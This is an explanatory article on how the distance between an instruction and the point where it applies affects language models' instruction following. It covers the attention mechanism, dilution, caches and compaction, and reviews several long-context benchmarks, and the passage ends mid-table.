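# Instruction distance in long contexts: why language models follow an instruction less well the further back it lies

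## How a language model uses an instruction given earlier

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People steer it by including instructions in that text, such as "answer only in French", "never give out a customer's address" or "put a comment above every function". Most models hold such an instruction only as part of the input text, and have to take account of it again for every word they produce. Models often follow the instruction less reliably the more text lies between it and the place where it applies, even when it is still in the input.

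### Tokens, the context window and the system prompt

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's overview of one of its Claude models, estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words under the current way of splitting text and about 750,000 under the older one.

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit is a million tokens for the current Claude models, and instructions, messages, documents, tool results and the model's answer all count towards it. Earlier exchanges in a conversation stay in the window, so the total grows with each new one. The same page warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the total grows.

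Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to govern all of it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote a hundred system prompts to test how long models keep following them. One was an instruction to always reply in French, which they tested by asking the model what it does in London as a tourist.

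The running example is a version of that case. The system prompt reads "Answer only in French". The user then pastes in an English report of 20,000 tokens (about 11,000 words, and only 2% of a million-token window) and asks in English what to see in London. Nothing in the question refers to the instruction. If the user had asked for a figure from the report, the wording of the question would have helped the model find it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a study of the rule files that programmers write for coding assistants, makes the same distinction when it describes an instruction as "an always-on rule, not a query answer".

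### From hidden states to the next token

Most current language models are transformers, or contain large parts of one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the example, the reply will begin in French only if the instruction has changed the hidden state at the end of the question enough to make a French word more probable than an English one.

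Attention is the part of a layer that lets one token's hidden state depend on other tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads working side by side. A head computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}\,v_j$$

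$q_t$ is the query of the current token, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, scores how well they match. The first formula, the softmax function, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers, so that the results are positive and add up to one. Each result $\alpha_{t,j}$ is an attention weight, the share of the head's attention that goes to token $j$. The sums stop at $t$ because a token cannot attend to later tokens.

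A head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so each new token reduces the share left for an instruction. This effect is called dilution. Suppose the French instruction takes five tokens and a head scores all tokens alike. The instruction gets 10% of the head's attention after 45 more tokens, and 0.025% after 20,000 more.

But heads do not score all tokens alike, and the exponential magnifies differences in score. If the five tokens of the instruction each score 8.3 higher than the rest, each weighs as much as about 4,000 ordinary tokens, and together they receive half of the head's attention against the whole report. Against 200,000 tokens, they would receive about 9%. How much dilution occurs in practice therefore depends on the scores a trained model produces, which cannot be worked out by arithmetic alone.

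The instruction can also influence the answer indirectly. Tokens early in the report attend to the instruction, so their hidden states carry some information about it, which passes to later tokens that attend to them. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) calls this route relay and distinguishes what the model's hidden states preserve of a prompt from what the generated text preserves. Once a model has written a few paragraphs in French, those paragraphs make it more likely to continue in French, whatever influence the original instruction still has.

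### What the model stores

A transformer stores the keys and values of old tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. A cached entry never has to change, because no token can attend to later ones. The vectors for the word "French" are therefore the same after 20,000 tokens as after twenty. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that the cache uses 327,680 bytes of memory per token for Llama-3-70B, an open 80-layer model from Meta. That is about 6.6 gigabytes for the running example.

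The attention formula has no term for word order. Reordering the earlier tokens without changing their keys and values leaves the weighted average unchanged. A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, a method of representing where tokens stand relative to one another. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector, partly because they thought it might work on sequences longer than those in training. Later models use other methods, but these may also work less well at unfamiliar lengths.

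In principle, distance should matter little in this design, because attention links any two tokens in a single step, however far apart they are. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as an advantage of attention, though they conceded that averaging over many positions blurs the result. They compared it with the recurrent model, which reads one token at a time and folds each into a state of fixed size. This keeps memory use constant, but the French instruction has to share that state with the 20,000 tokens of English. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced an influential recurrent model, notes that attention does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent model is only as good as its compression.

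Many recent models combine full-attention layers with layers that either use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size state, or read only a window of recent tokens. Full-attention layers are the minority in Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). In such a model, only the full-attention layers can look up an instruction 20,000 tokens back.

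### Instruction distance

Instruction distance is the number of tokens between an instruction and the point where the model must apply it. In the running example, it is 20,000 tokens plus the few in the question. Each token the model writes adds one to this distance. *LongIns* (2024), a test that compared an instruction given once at the start with one repeated before every question, already used the term "distance of instruction dependency".

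Input length is the total number of tokens the model receives, and it can grow while instruction distance stays put. Position is where in the input the instruction stands. Four arrangements of the example, with the question always last, show how the quantities come apart:

| Order of the input | Instruction distance | Input length | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, 20,000 tokens of English, question | 20,000 | 20,000 | start |
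| 10,000 tokens of English, instruction, 10,000 more, question | 10,000 | 20,000 | middle |
| 20,000 tokens of English, instruction, question | near zero | 20,000 | end |
| Instruction, 10,000 tokens of English, question | 10,000 | 10,000 | start |

No single series of tests can isolate the effect of an instruction's distance. Moving the instruction within an input of fixed length also changes its position, and keeping it at the start while adding text after it also changes the input's length. Much of the older research used only one such series.

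Position seems to have an effect of its own. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes the best-known result, in which Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions most accurately when the passage they needed was at the very beginning or very end of the input, and noticeably less accurately when it was in the middle. If only distance mattered, accuracy would have been lowest with the passage at the beginning. But those tests involved looking up facts, and the effect may be different for a rule that applies throughout.

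The number of instructions also affects how well a model follows them, separately from distance. *@skills* (2026) reports from earlier work that adherence falls to 68% for the best model when it has to satisfy 500 constraints at once. A test that lengthens its input by adding rules therefore measures the effect of the number of rules as well as the effect of distance. The running example has one rule, and the filler contains none.

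### Two senses of forgetting

A model may answer the London question in English because it no longer has access to the instruction. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages once the window is full. Some systems save memory by evicting tokens that seem less useful from the key-value cache, as *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (2026) describes. The user may still see the instruction in the transcript after the model has lost access to it. Long-running agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often rely on compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how software replaces the older history with a summary as the window fills. If the summary omits the line about French, the model no longer has that instruction to follow.

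In the other sense, the text is still present but has little effect. Xiang compares it to a remark about the weather at the start of a long conversation, which nobody has deleted but which "has simply stopped mattering". A direct check is to ask the model to repeat the instruction. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses "retrieval" to mean finding and reciting a passage from the input. Retention is broader and means how much earlier text still affects what the model computes now, whether or not the model can recite it.

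A model can recall an instruction without following it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found that models developing research ideas over several turns could restate their brief with 97.3% accuracy but often violated it. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) induced this failure artificially, using almost the same instruction as in the running example. They gave hybrid models the line "Answer only in French", then erased the recurrent state and left the key-value cache. The model still named French when asked which language it should use, but replied in English to an English greeting.

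A recurrent state doesn't fit either sense neatly, because the model can no longer look up the words in it, but they may still shape the reply. When Afendulev and colleagues instead erased the cache and kept the recurrent state, the model answered the greeting in French.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis under test is that these failures come from how models retain and compress information over long sequences, not only from their architecture. Four more specific explanations compete and partly overlap with it, and each predicts something different about the French instruction.

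If dilution is the cause, a model should follow an instruction less well as the number of tokens it attends to grows. The position of the extra tokens should matter little, so 20,000 tokens of English placed before the instruction should do about as much harm as 20,000 placed after it. Hiding the extra tokens from attention should undo the harm. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, attention spreads out without limit as the sequence grows. Experiments are needed to show whether this spreading makes models miss instructions.

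Masking the English report can distinguish a position limit from dilution. If we mask the report but keep the original position numbers, the model can attend only to the instruction and the question, which are still 20,000 positions apart. This should remove the loss if dilution causes it, but not if the cause is how the model represents large distances.

In human writing, earlier sentences influence later ones steadily less as the distance between them grows. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) found this pattern in all ten of the collections it examined. A model trained to predict such text may learn that distant words seldom help. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* proposed that a bias of this kind in training data is the root cause of models' weakness at using the middle of long inputs. If so, two models with the same architecture should behave differently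 after different training, and training on suitable examples should reduce the weakness without any change to the architecture.

If the model's memory is lossy, it should be unable to recite the instruction and would have to guess which language it was told to use. This explanation fits recurrent models, trimmed caches and summaries, which all discard information. It fits an ordinary transformer poorly, because the cached entry for "French" is intact. Lossy memory is also the most literal reading of the hypothesis, and a model that recites the instruction perfectly and then answers in English counts against that reading. Such a case is still consistent with a looser reading, in which the record is complete but the instruction now affects the computation less.

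More than one of these explanations may be true at once. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (Chang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the forgetting of remote information and the dilution of attention as separate causes of failure on long texts. One cause can also worsen another. If a model favours recent words, an old instruction receives lower scores, and with a smaller lead in score it loses its share of attention after fewer tokens. A fall in attention to the instruction is therefore weak evidence that dilution itself is the cause, since training may have set the scores that allowed the fall.

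## Tests that move the instruction away from the work

Most tests of long inputs hide a fact somewhere in the text and put the question at the end, so the instruction is never far from the answer. Fewer tests place an instruction far from the work it applies to, as with the French instruction. Some of these vary the number of times the instruction appears, as well as its position and the input length.

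### One instruction at the start, or one before every question

*LongIns*, from 2024, gives the model an exam with the answers already filled in, about a tenth of them wrong. The model has to list the question numbers of the wrong answers. All questions in an exam are of one type, such as translation or multiple-choice physics. The exams come in seven lengths from 256 to 16,384 tokens, with about 1.4 questions per 100 tokens, so the longest holds some 230 questions.

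The score is the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$, the share of listed numbers that really are wrong answers, with recall $R$, the share of wrong answers that the model lists:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a paper contains 25 wrong answers and the model lists 20 numbers, 10 of them correct, then $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.4 and the score is 0.44, or 44 on the 100-point scale used below.

The main version of the exam describes the task once, before the first question. A second version repeats the description before every question. The table gives five models' scores, first with the single description and then with the repeated one.

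| Model | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 / 74.9 | 55.4 / 67.0 | 31.5 / 54.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.6 / 71.6 | 59.1 / 59.4 | 40.9 / 44.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.6 / 53.0 | 34.8 / 33.8 | 12.2 / 14.0 |
| GLM-4 | 69.2 / 60.3 | 56.1 / 46.1 | 12.0 / 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 45.7 / 67.7 | 19.3 / 51.0 | 3.1 / 37.3 |

*LongIns* concludes that most models are sensitive to the distance between an instruction and the questions it applies to. Some of the scores look like an effect of distance. At 16,384 tokens, all ten models with scores in both versions did better with the repeated description. At 256 tokens, where no question is far from the instruction, only eight of fifteen did. The pattern is clearest in GLM-4, which scored 9 points lower with repetition at the shortest length and 22 points higher at the longest. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did worse with repetition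 up to 2,048 tokens and better beyond that, but the difference was always less than two points.

Distance can hardly explain why DeepSeek-Chat gained 22 points from repetition at only 256 tokens, so something else about the repeated format must have helped. One possibility is the number of reminders. In the longest papers, repetition brings the instruction closer to each question but also supplies about 230 copies of it.

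Even if distance explained the whole difference between the versions, much of the decline would remain unexplained. GPT-4o lost 39 points between the shortest and longest papers with one description, and 21 when every question had its own. GPT-4-Turbo lost 29 and 27 points respectively. Lack of knowledge is not the reason, since GPT-4-Turbo judged 95.7% of questions correctly when given them one at a time. A longer paper also has more questions to check, and putting the instructions closer to each question doesn't reduce that number.

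Both versions also end with the same request to list the wrong answers, so only the description of the task is ever far away. After a hundred questions of one type, a model may not need that description to infer the task.

A third version mixes different types of question, each with its own instruction. At 16,384 tokens, GPT-4o scored 51.2 and GPT-4-Turbo scored 44.2. *LongIns* takes the generally higher scores as further evidence that models follow an instruction better when it is nearby. However, six of the eighteen models have exactly the same scores here as in the version with one description, to the second decimal and at every length. A copying error seems more likely than different questions producing identical scores. The comparison therefore rests on the other twelve models, and the six doubtful ones are all small.

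The GPT and Yi models spotted wrong answers best near the beginning of a paper and did gradually worse further down. An advantage for text at the start of the input could explain this, but a simple preference for recent text can't, because the early questions are closest to the task description and furthest from the closing request.

### Instructions before or after the text

A simpler test puts the same instruction first or last. *BAMBOO* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2023) did this with four early long-context models and remarked that responses often failed to match the task, especially when the instruction came at the beginning of a long input. But moving the instruction to the end did not always raise scores. On questions about meeting transcripts of up to 16,000 tokens, ChatGLM2's score rose from 34% to 61% with the move. When the task was to name the speaker of a meeting's last line,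 however, ChatGPT was right 20.5% of the time with the instruction first and 9.5% with it last.

One reason for such mixed results may be that when the instruction comes last, the model processes the whole text before reaching it. An instruction at the start is further from the answer, but it can influence how the model represents everything in between. Dong and colleagues also counted the question as part of the instruction, so their results partly concern looking up information.

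*LongReason* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moved only the final question of a reasoning problem. With the question last, GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 77.3% at 8,000 tokens to 73.4% at 128,000. With the question first, it fell significantly as the text grew. The text was the same length in both arrangements, so length alone can't explain the difference.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, added a middle position. They used United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and put the block of instructions at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Accuracy was higher near the instructions than further away. This is better evidence for distance than a comparison of the two ends, because the region of good performance moved with the instructions. However, the model's tasks in this benchmark are to answer questions about the document or fill its gaps, so the result again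 concerns how models use a text, not how they follow a standing rule about how to answer.

### Distance created by the model's own writing

When a model writes a long text, its own output separates it from its instructions, without any filler. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) had models write documents meant to be about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long, such as a diary for a whole year or a floor-by-floor description of a skyscraper. The prompt contained instructions for particular points in the document, such as a gym on the 34th floor, a shopping centre on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th upwards. Each prompt had five instructions for single points, one for a range and one for a repeating interval.

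A random draw determines which floor gets the gym, so the model must follow similar instructions early in some documents and late in others. This is a strength of the design because the late instructions are not inherently harder than the early ones.

Adherence declined noticeably once the output passed about 4,000 tokens and kept falling as the output approached 16,000. Some models described the first few floors correctly and then departed from the plan. Overall scores were low even in the shorter version, where the best model, GPT-4o-mini, carried out 33.4% of the instructions.

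Many of these failures had little to do with forgetting. Some models stopped early, and GPT-4o tended to write a few sample entries instead of the full document. Llama-3.1-70B completed 79% of the required sections in the shorter version and 63% in the longer one, and the share of all instructions it carried out fell from 29.2% to 26.3%. But its success rate on instructions for the parts of the document it reached rose from 34.4% to 43.3%. This rate rose for all eleven models with scores at both lengths.

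Distance could still be harmful despite that rise, because a model that stops early faces only the early instructions. But the rise does mean that the lower totals in the longer version come largely from sections the models never wrote. The decline within a document is better evidence, though repetition could explain part of it. About 45% of the long outputs were heavily repetitive, and a model stuck in a loop will miss the garden on the 60th floor whether or not distance has weakened the instruction's effect. Models also did worst on the repeating instructions, which require them to count as well as remember.

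Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the decline, which their experiment can't tell apart. The models may fail to keep attending to the relevant context, or they may have had too little training on long inputs, since most of their instruction-following training examples are under 200 tokens long.

More recent models show a similar decline with a much simpler rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a file telling it to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked". Like the French instruction, this single rule is trivial and easy to check. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the file, no model ever wrote the comment.

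On average, each further function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. At that rate, an agent that began by complying 75% of the time would comply 56% of the time fifteen functions later. The actual decline was much less regular. It was about 17% per function when the agent built a new dashboard and under 5% when it reworked a sidebar, and there was no decline on average when it added a login system. The experiment was also not designed to test for this pattern.

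Two results suggest that distance is not the whole explanation. In sessions with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function, so omissions did not require a long run of code. In the dashboard task, compliance fell from 98% to 14% over the session in files for interface components but stayed high in files for pages and layouts. Distance alone should have reduced compliance in both. The agent's own omissions may also matter, because each function without the comment is an example it can imitate when writing the next one.

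### Short distances and conflicting instructions

The same experiment varied the rule's position in a 250-line file. Compliance was 67.7% with the rule on line 2 and 61.8% with it on line 250, a difference that could be due to chance. Varying the file's length from 25 to 500 lines also had no detectable effect. These distances are small compared with the amount of text an agent later reads and writes, so the result is weak evidence about how well a model follows an instruction 20,000 tokens back.

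Other studies of short prompts also give mixed results on whether position matters. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relation between an instruction's place in a list of ten and how often models followed it. But *Instruction Capacity* describes an earlier experiment in which models had to use between 3 and 20 given words in a text, and a word's place in the list made a difference for every model.

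*The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared identical instructions placed in the system prompt, the user's message and a tool description, and also tested repeating them. Compliance ranged from 26% for the tool description to 65% with repetition. But the content of the instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its position did. Researchers who test only one or two instructions could easily mistake the difficulty of an instruction for an effect of its position.

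Order has a clearer effect when two instructions contradict each other. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed conflicting instructions inside realistic material, such as a system prompt of about 200 words, a user's request or a file the agent had opened. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. The open model gpt-oss followed the system prompt's instruction 76% to 85% of the time when the instructions stood alone, and 46% to 70% when text surrounded them.

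The later instruction in such a test is nearer, but a model may also treat it as a correction of the earlier one, which is often what people intend, so the result does not isolate the effect of distance. It does suggest a complication for the running example, where the user's recent question is in English. Nobody has asked for an English answer, but the question may act as a weak signal to give one.

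### The size of the loss in models of 2026

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, controlled the position of the task, the length of the input and the kind of filler. They placed school mathematics problems either at the end of the input or in the middle, with filler on both sides. The inputs were 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long, so a problem in the middle of the longest input was about 32,000 tokens before the answer. With 50 problems per condition, each score has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

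When the filler was unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news articles, distance made little difference to most of the five older models tested. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-v2-Flash scored within 4 points of their usual result at every length. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at 64,000 tokens, which might be chance. Only the small Qwen 2.5-7B clearly did worse, losing about 30 points at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

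The results were very different when the filler was other mathematics problems. The table shows how many percentage points four flagship models from 2026 lost or gained when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

| Model | Filler with solutions, 64,000 tokens | Filler without solutions, 8,000 | Without solutions, 32,000 | Without solutions, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 | −16 | −18 |
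| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 | −40 | −50 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 | −38 | −34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 | −44 | −54 |

Unsolved problems did far more harm than solved ones at the same distance, and the harm did not grow much with distance. The average loss with unsolved problems was 36 points at 8,000 tokens, about 35 at 32,000 and 39 at 64,000. In these models, the content of the intervening text mattered much more than its length.

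When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' errors matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models had often solved the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that the "positional sensitivity" they report may partly be interference from competing questions. Solving the wrong problem is still a failure to carry out the instruction, but it seems to happen only when there are rival instructions.

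They also tried stating the problem twice in the middle, which adds a reminder without bringing the task closer to the answer. At 8,000 tokens with unsolved problems as filler, this raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 40% to 92% and GLM-5.1's from 64% to 86%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 4 points. Reminders can help even when the distance stays the same, which weakens the inference that *LongIns* drew from repeated instructions. Putting the problem closer to the answer also helped. With one copy in the middle and one at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy at this length.

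Of these conditions, the one with unrelated prose is most like a French instruction followed by a plain English report, and most models lost almost nothing in it. Zhang and colleagues ran only the older five models with prose, not the newer four. They also tested a problem that the model solves once, whereas a rule about language has to hold for every sentence of the reply. The decline in Claude Code's comments suggests that following such a rule may be harder.

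Searches found no test of instruction following at measured distances for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the size of the loss in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown. Developers' published results may not help much. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 and found no scores from any of seven established families of long-context tests. All four tables included scores for coding and agent tasks, but these tasks don't control where the instruction appears in the context.

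## Separating distance from length, distraction and failed retrieval

Pasting a 20,000-token report after the French instruction moves the instruction further from the answer, lengthens the input, and gives the model more text to distract it. The model may also fail to find the instruction at all. In 2025, Du and colleagues tried to separate these effects in controlled experiments. They tested how models use facts rather than standing instructions, but the same causes could affect both.

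### Reciting the evidence and still failing

Du and colleagues split each short test problem into two parts. The evidence contains the information needed to solve the problem, and the question says what to work out and how to give the answer. They put the evidence at the start of the input, in one piece, to make it as easy as possible to find, and the question at the end. Up to 30,000 tokens of filler, at first taken from Paul Graham's essays, separate the two.

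| Task | Evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | Values of 50 variables | Add up three of them |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | A problem with worked steps | What to calculate |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | Description of a problem | The question and four options |
| HumanEval (programming) | A function's definition and description | The instruction to write it |

HumanEval comes the closest of these to testing a distant instruction, because the description of what the program should do is at the far end of the input.

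To check retrieval, the researchers asked the models in separate runs to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, passed on 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, the same number as without filler. Yet its accuracy on the problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost two-thirds of its margin over chance. Mistral-7B, the other open model, copied 99% of the variable lists correctly but got only 2% of the sums right, down from 68%.

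Retrieval was sometimes worse. On MMLU, Mistral's recitation score fell by 29 points at 30,000 tokens, more than its accuracy did. The results at 15,000 tokens separate the effect of length from failed retrieval more clearly, because no recitation score had dropped by more than 8.2 points, while accuracy had dropped by 9 to 60 points.

A model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to look it up when solving a problem. The recitation prompt specified which passages to copy, and each copied word helps a model find the next. The MMLU prompt required only the number of the right option, so the model had to find the evidence and reason about it without writing out either step. The recitation check therefore shows that the evidence was still accessible, but not that the model used it.

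### Four versions of the filler

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. Next they moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, which put the evidence beside the question without changing the input's length. Finally, they put the filler back in the middle and masked it from attention without changing the position numbers, which is the test proposed earlier for the French example.

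The table shows how many percentage points each model lost at 30,000 tokens. The last row is the plain average of the eight rows above it.

| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before evidence | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
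| Llama, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Average | | 40.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 26.2 |

Whitespace did much less harm than essays, so the content of the filler matters. But it still cost the models 24 points on average.

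Dilution can't explain the loss with masked filler, because the model can attend only to the same tokens as in the short problem. The average loss also grew with the gap, from 6 points with 3,750 masked tokens to about 14 with 7,500 or 15,000 and 26 with 30,000. The cause must be something about the distance itself or how the model represents it.

With the evidence beside the question, losses still ranged from 7 to 20 points. Distance can't explain these losses, but dilution could, since the model can attend to the whitespace. Comparing the two whitespace columns gives a rough estimate of what distance adds to the effect of length. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced the average loss from 24 points to 14. For Llama, the move made almost no difference on MMLU or GSM8K but more than halved the loss on sums.

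So neither dilution nor distance can explain all of these losses. Du and colleagues conclude that the sheer length of an input hurts performance, even with perfect retrieval and no distraction. The masked result doesn't quite support that wording, because a masked input is long only in its position numbers.

### How far the results can be trusted

Du and colleagues ran the full set of controls on only two small models, and ran each experiment once. Mistral's score on GSM8K without filler was 70.6% in one experiment and 64.2% in another, so differences of a few points between columns are weak evidence of a real effect.

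They also tested three closed models, but only with whitespace between the evidence and the question. They skipped the recitation check because these models sometimes refused to recite. Most losses were much smaller. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and no more than about 3 on any other task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K and lost at most 4 on any other task.

The results for Claude are harder to interpret. Its MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Poor reasoning alone should not push a score below chance, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required form. Claude's scores for variable sums and HumanEval are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error. The scores seem to belong to HumanEval, because 90.2% corresponds to solving 148 of its 164 problems, while all the other scores on sums are whole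 percentages.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that masking is not a fair test of length. Liu hid one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) and asked for the code. At the full length, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time when it was masked.

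Since masking harmless text does so much damage, the damage can't be the normal effect of that text. Liu attributes it to a long jump in the masked input's position numbers, of a kind that never occurs in training. Liu reproduced the effect on MMLU with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. The masking experiments still show that a model can fail without dilution, but they are a poor guide to how much an ordinary 20,000-token report would weaken the French instruction.

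Whitespace is also a poor substitute. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU questions with and without 4,096 tokens of filler. The model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the filler masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Du and colleagues chose whitespace because they expected it to distract least, but it hurt this model's score far more than neutral text did. Their only test with the evidence beside the question used whitespace, so part of the loss they attributed to length may come from the unusual input.

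Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and the models in the code-finding task had at most 3 billion parameters. In Du and colleagues' experiments, ordinary essays hurt performance more than whitespace did in every row of the table. Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it doesn't hurt simple retrieval.

### Rival text and extra work

Liu also filled the same positions with sentences in the same form as the hidden one. Many gave codes for other things, and some gave a second, conflicting code for the river. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The conflicting codes caused most of the drop. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested answered correctly at least 97% of the time without a conflicting code and between 25% and 52% of the time with one or more.

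The share of attention on the true code predicted these failures much better than input length did, explaining 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, compared with 2% to 8% for length. This fits dilution by a few strong competitors better than dilution by sheer numbers. Liu did not test whether changing the attention weights would change accuracy, so the link is a correlation.

Other experiments also found that accuracy fell when more of the filler was hard to tell from the target, even though the amount of filler stayed fixed. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept 50 distracting passages in the input and varied how many closely resembled the target. Accuracy was 100% with no close matches, 67% with one and 33% with two. With 50, the model failed all 15 trials, though this is a small sample. *The First Drop of Ink*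 (2026) gradually replaced easy or random passages with hard distractors. According to Liu's summary, accuracy collapsed by the time the hard distractors made up a tenth of the context.

These results agree with the earlier finding that unsolved mathematics problems did far more harm as filler than unrelated prose did. On this evidence, an English report on another subject should do little to weaken the instruction "Answer only in French", because it contains no competing instruction. A report that quoted instructions to answer in German would be more likely to interfere.

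Longer inputs often require more work as well as containing more text, which can make the effect of length look larger than it is. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on proving statements from a set of logical facts and rules. At first, each input contained only what the proof needed, so longer inputs nearly always meant longer proofs, and a statistical analysis attributed almost the whole decline in performance to input length. When models then had to produce both short and long proofs from the same input, input length and proof length had comparable effects.

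In *LongIns*, too, longer exams contained more questions. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many items to process in one prompt and tested the effects of length and number of items separately. Adding meaningless sentences raised the average length of an item from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates barely changed for a given number of items. This supports the suspicion that the number of questions caused much of the decline in *LongIns*, though the result may not hold for much longer filler.

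Length may also hurt performance by shortening a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. A few hundred irrelevant tokens could be enough to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer inputs cut it by half. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. A model could therefore find every fact it needs in a long input and still fail because it reasons less about them. This effect should matter more for complicated rules than for an instruction to answer in French, which requires hardly any reasoning.

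### Gaps between related facts

Du and colleagues did not test ordinary prose placed before the evidence. In *Lost in the Distance*, Wang, Kojima and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with passages from novels. Their inputs first named two people, the "first person" and the "second person", and later described what each was known for. To answer a question about the puppeteer, for example, a model had to connect the description to the right name.

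The table shows scores for two types of question with increasing amounts of filler between the names and the descriptions. Each score is an F1 measure of the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Model and question | No filler | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, describe the named person | 98.8 | 79.2 | 65.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4, name the person described | 99.2 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
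| Gemini 1.5 Pro, describe the named person | 97.7 | 61.9 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
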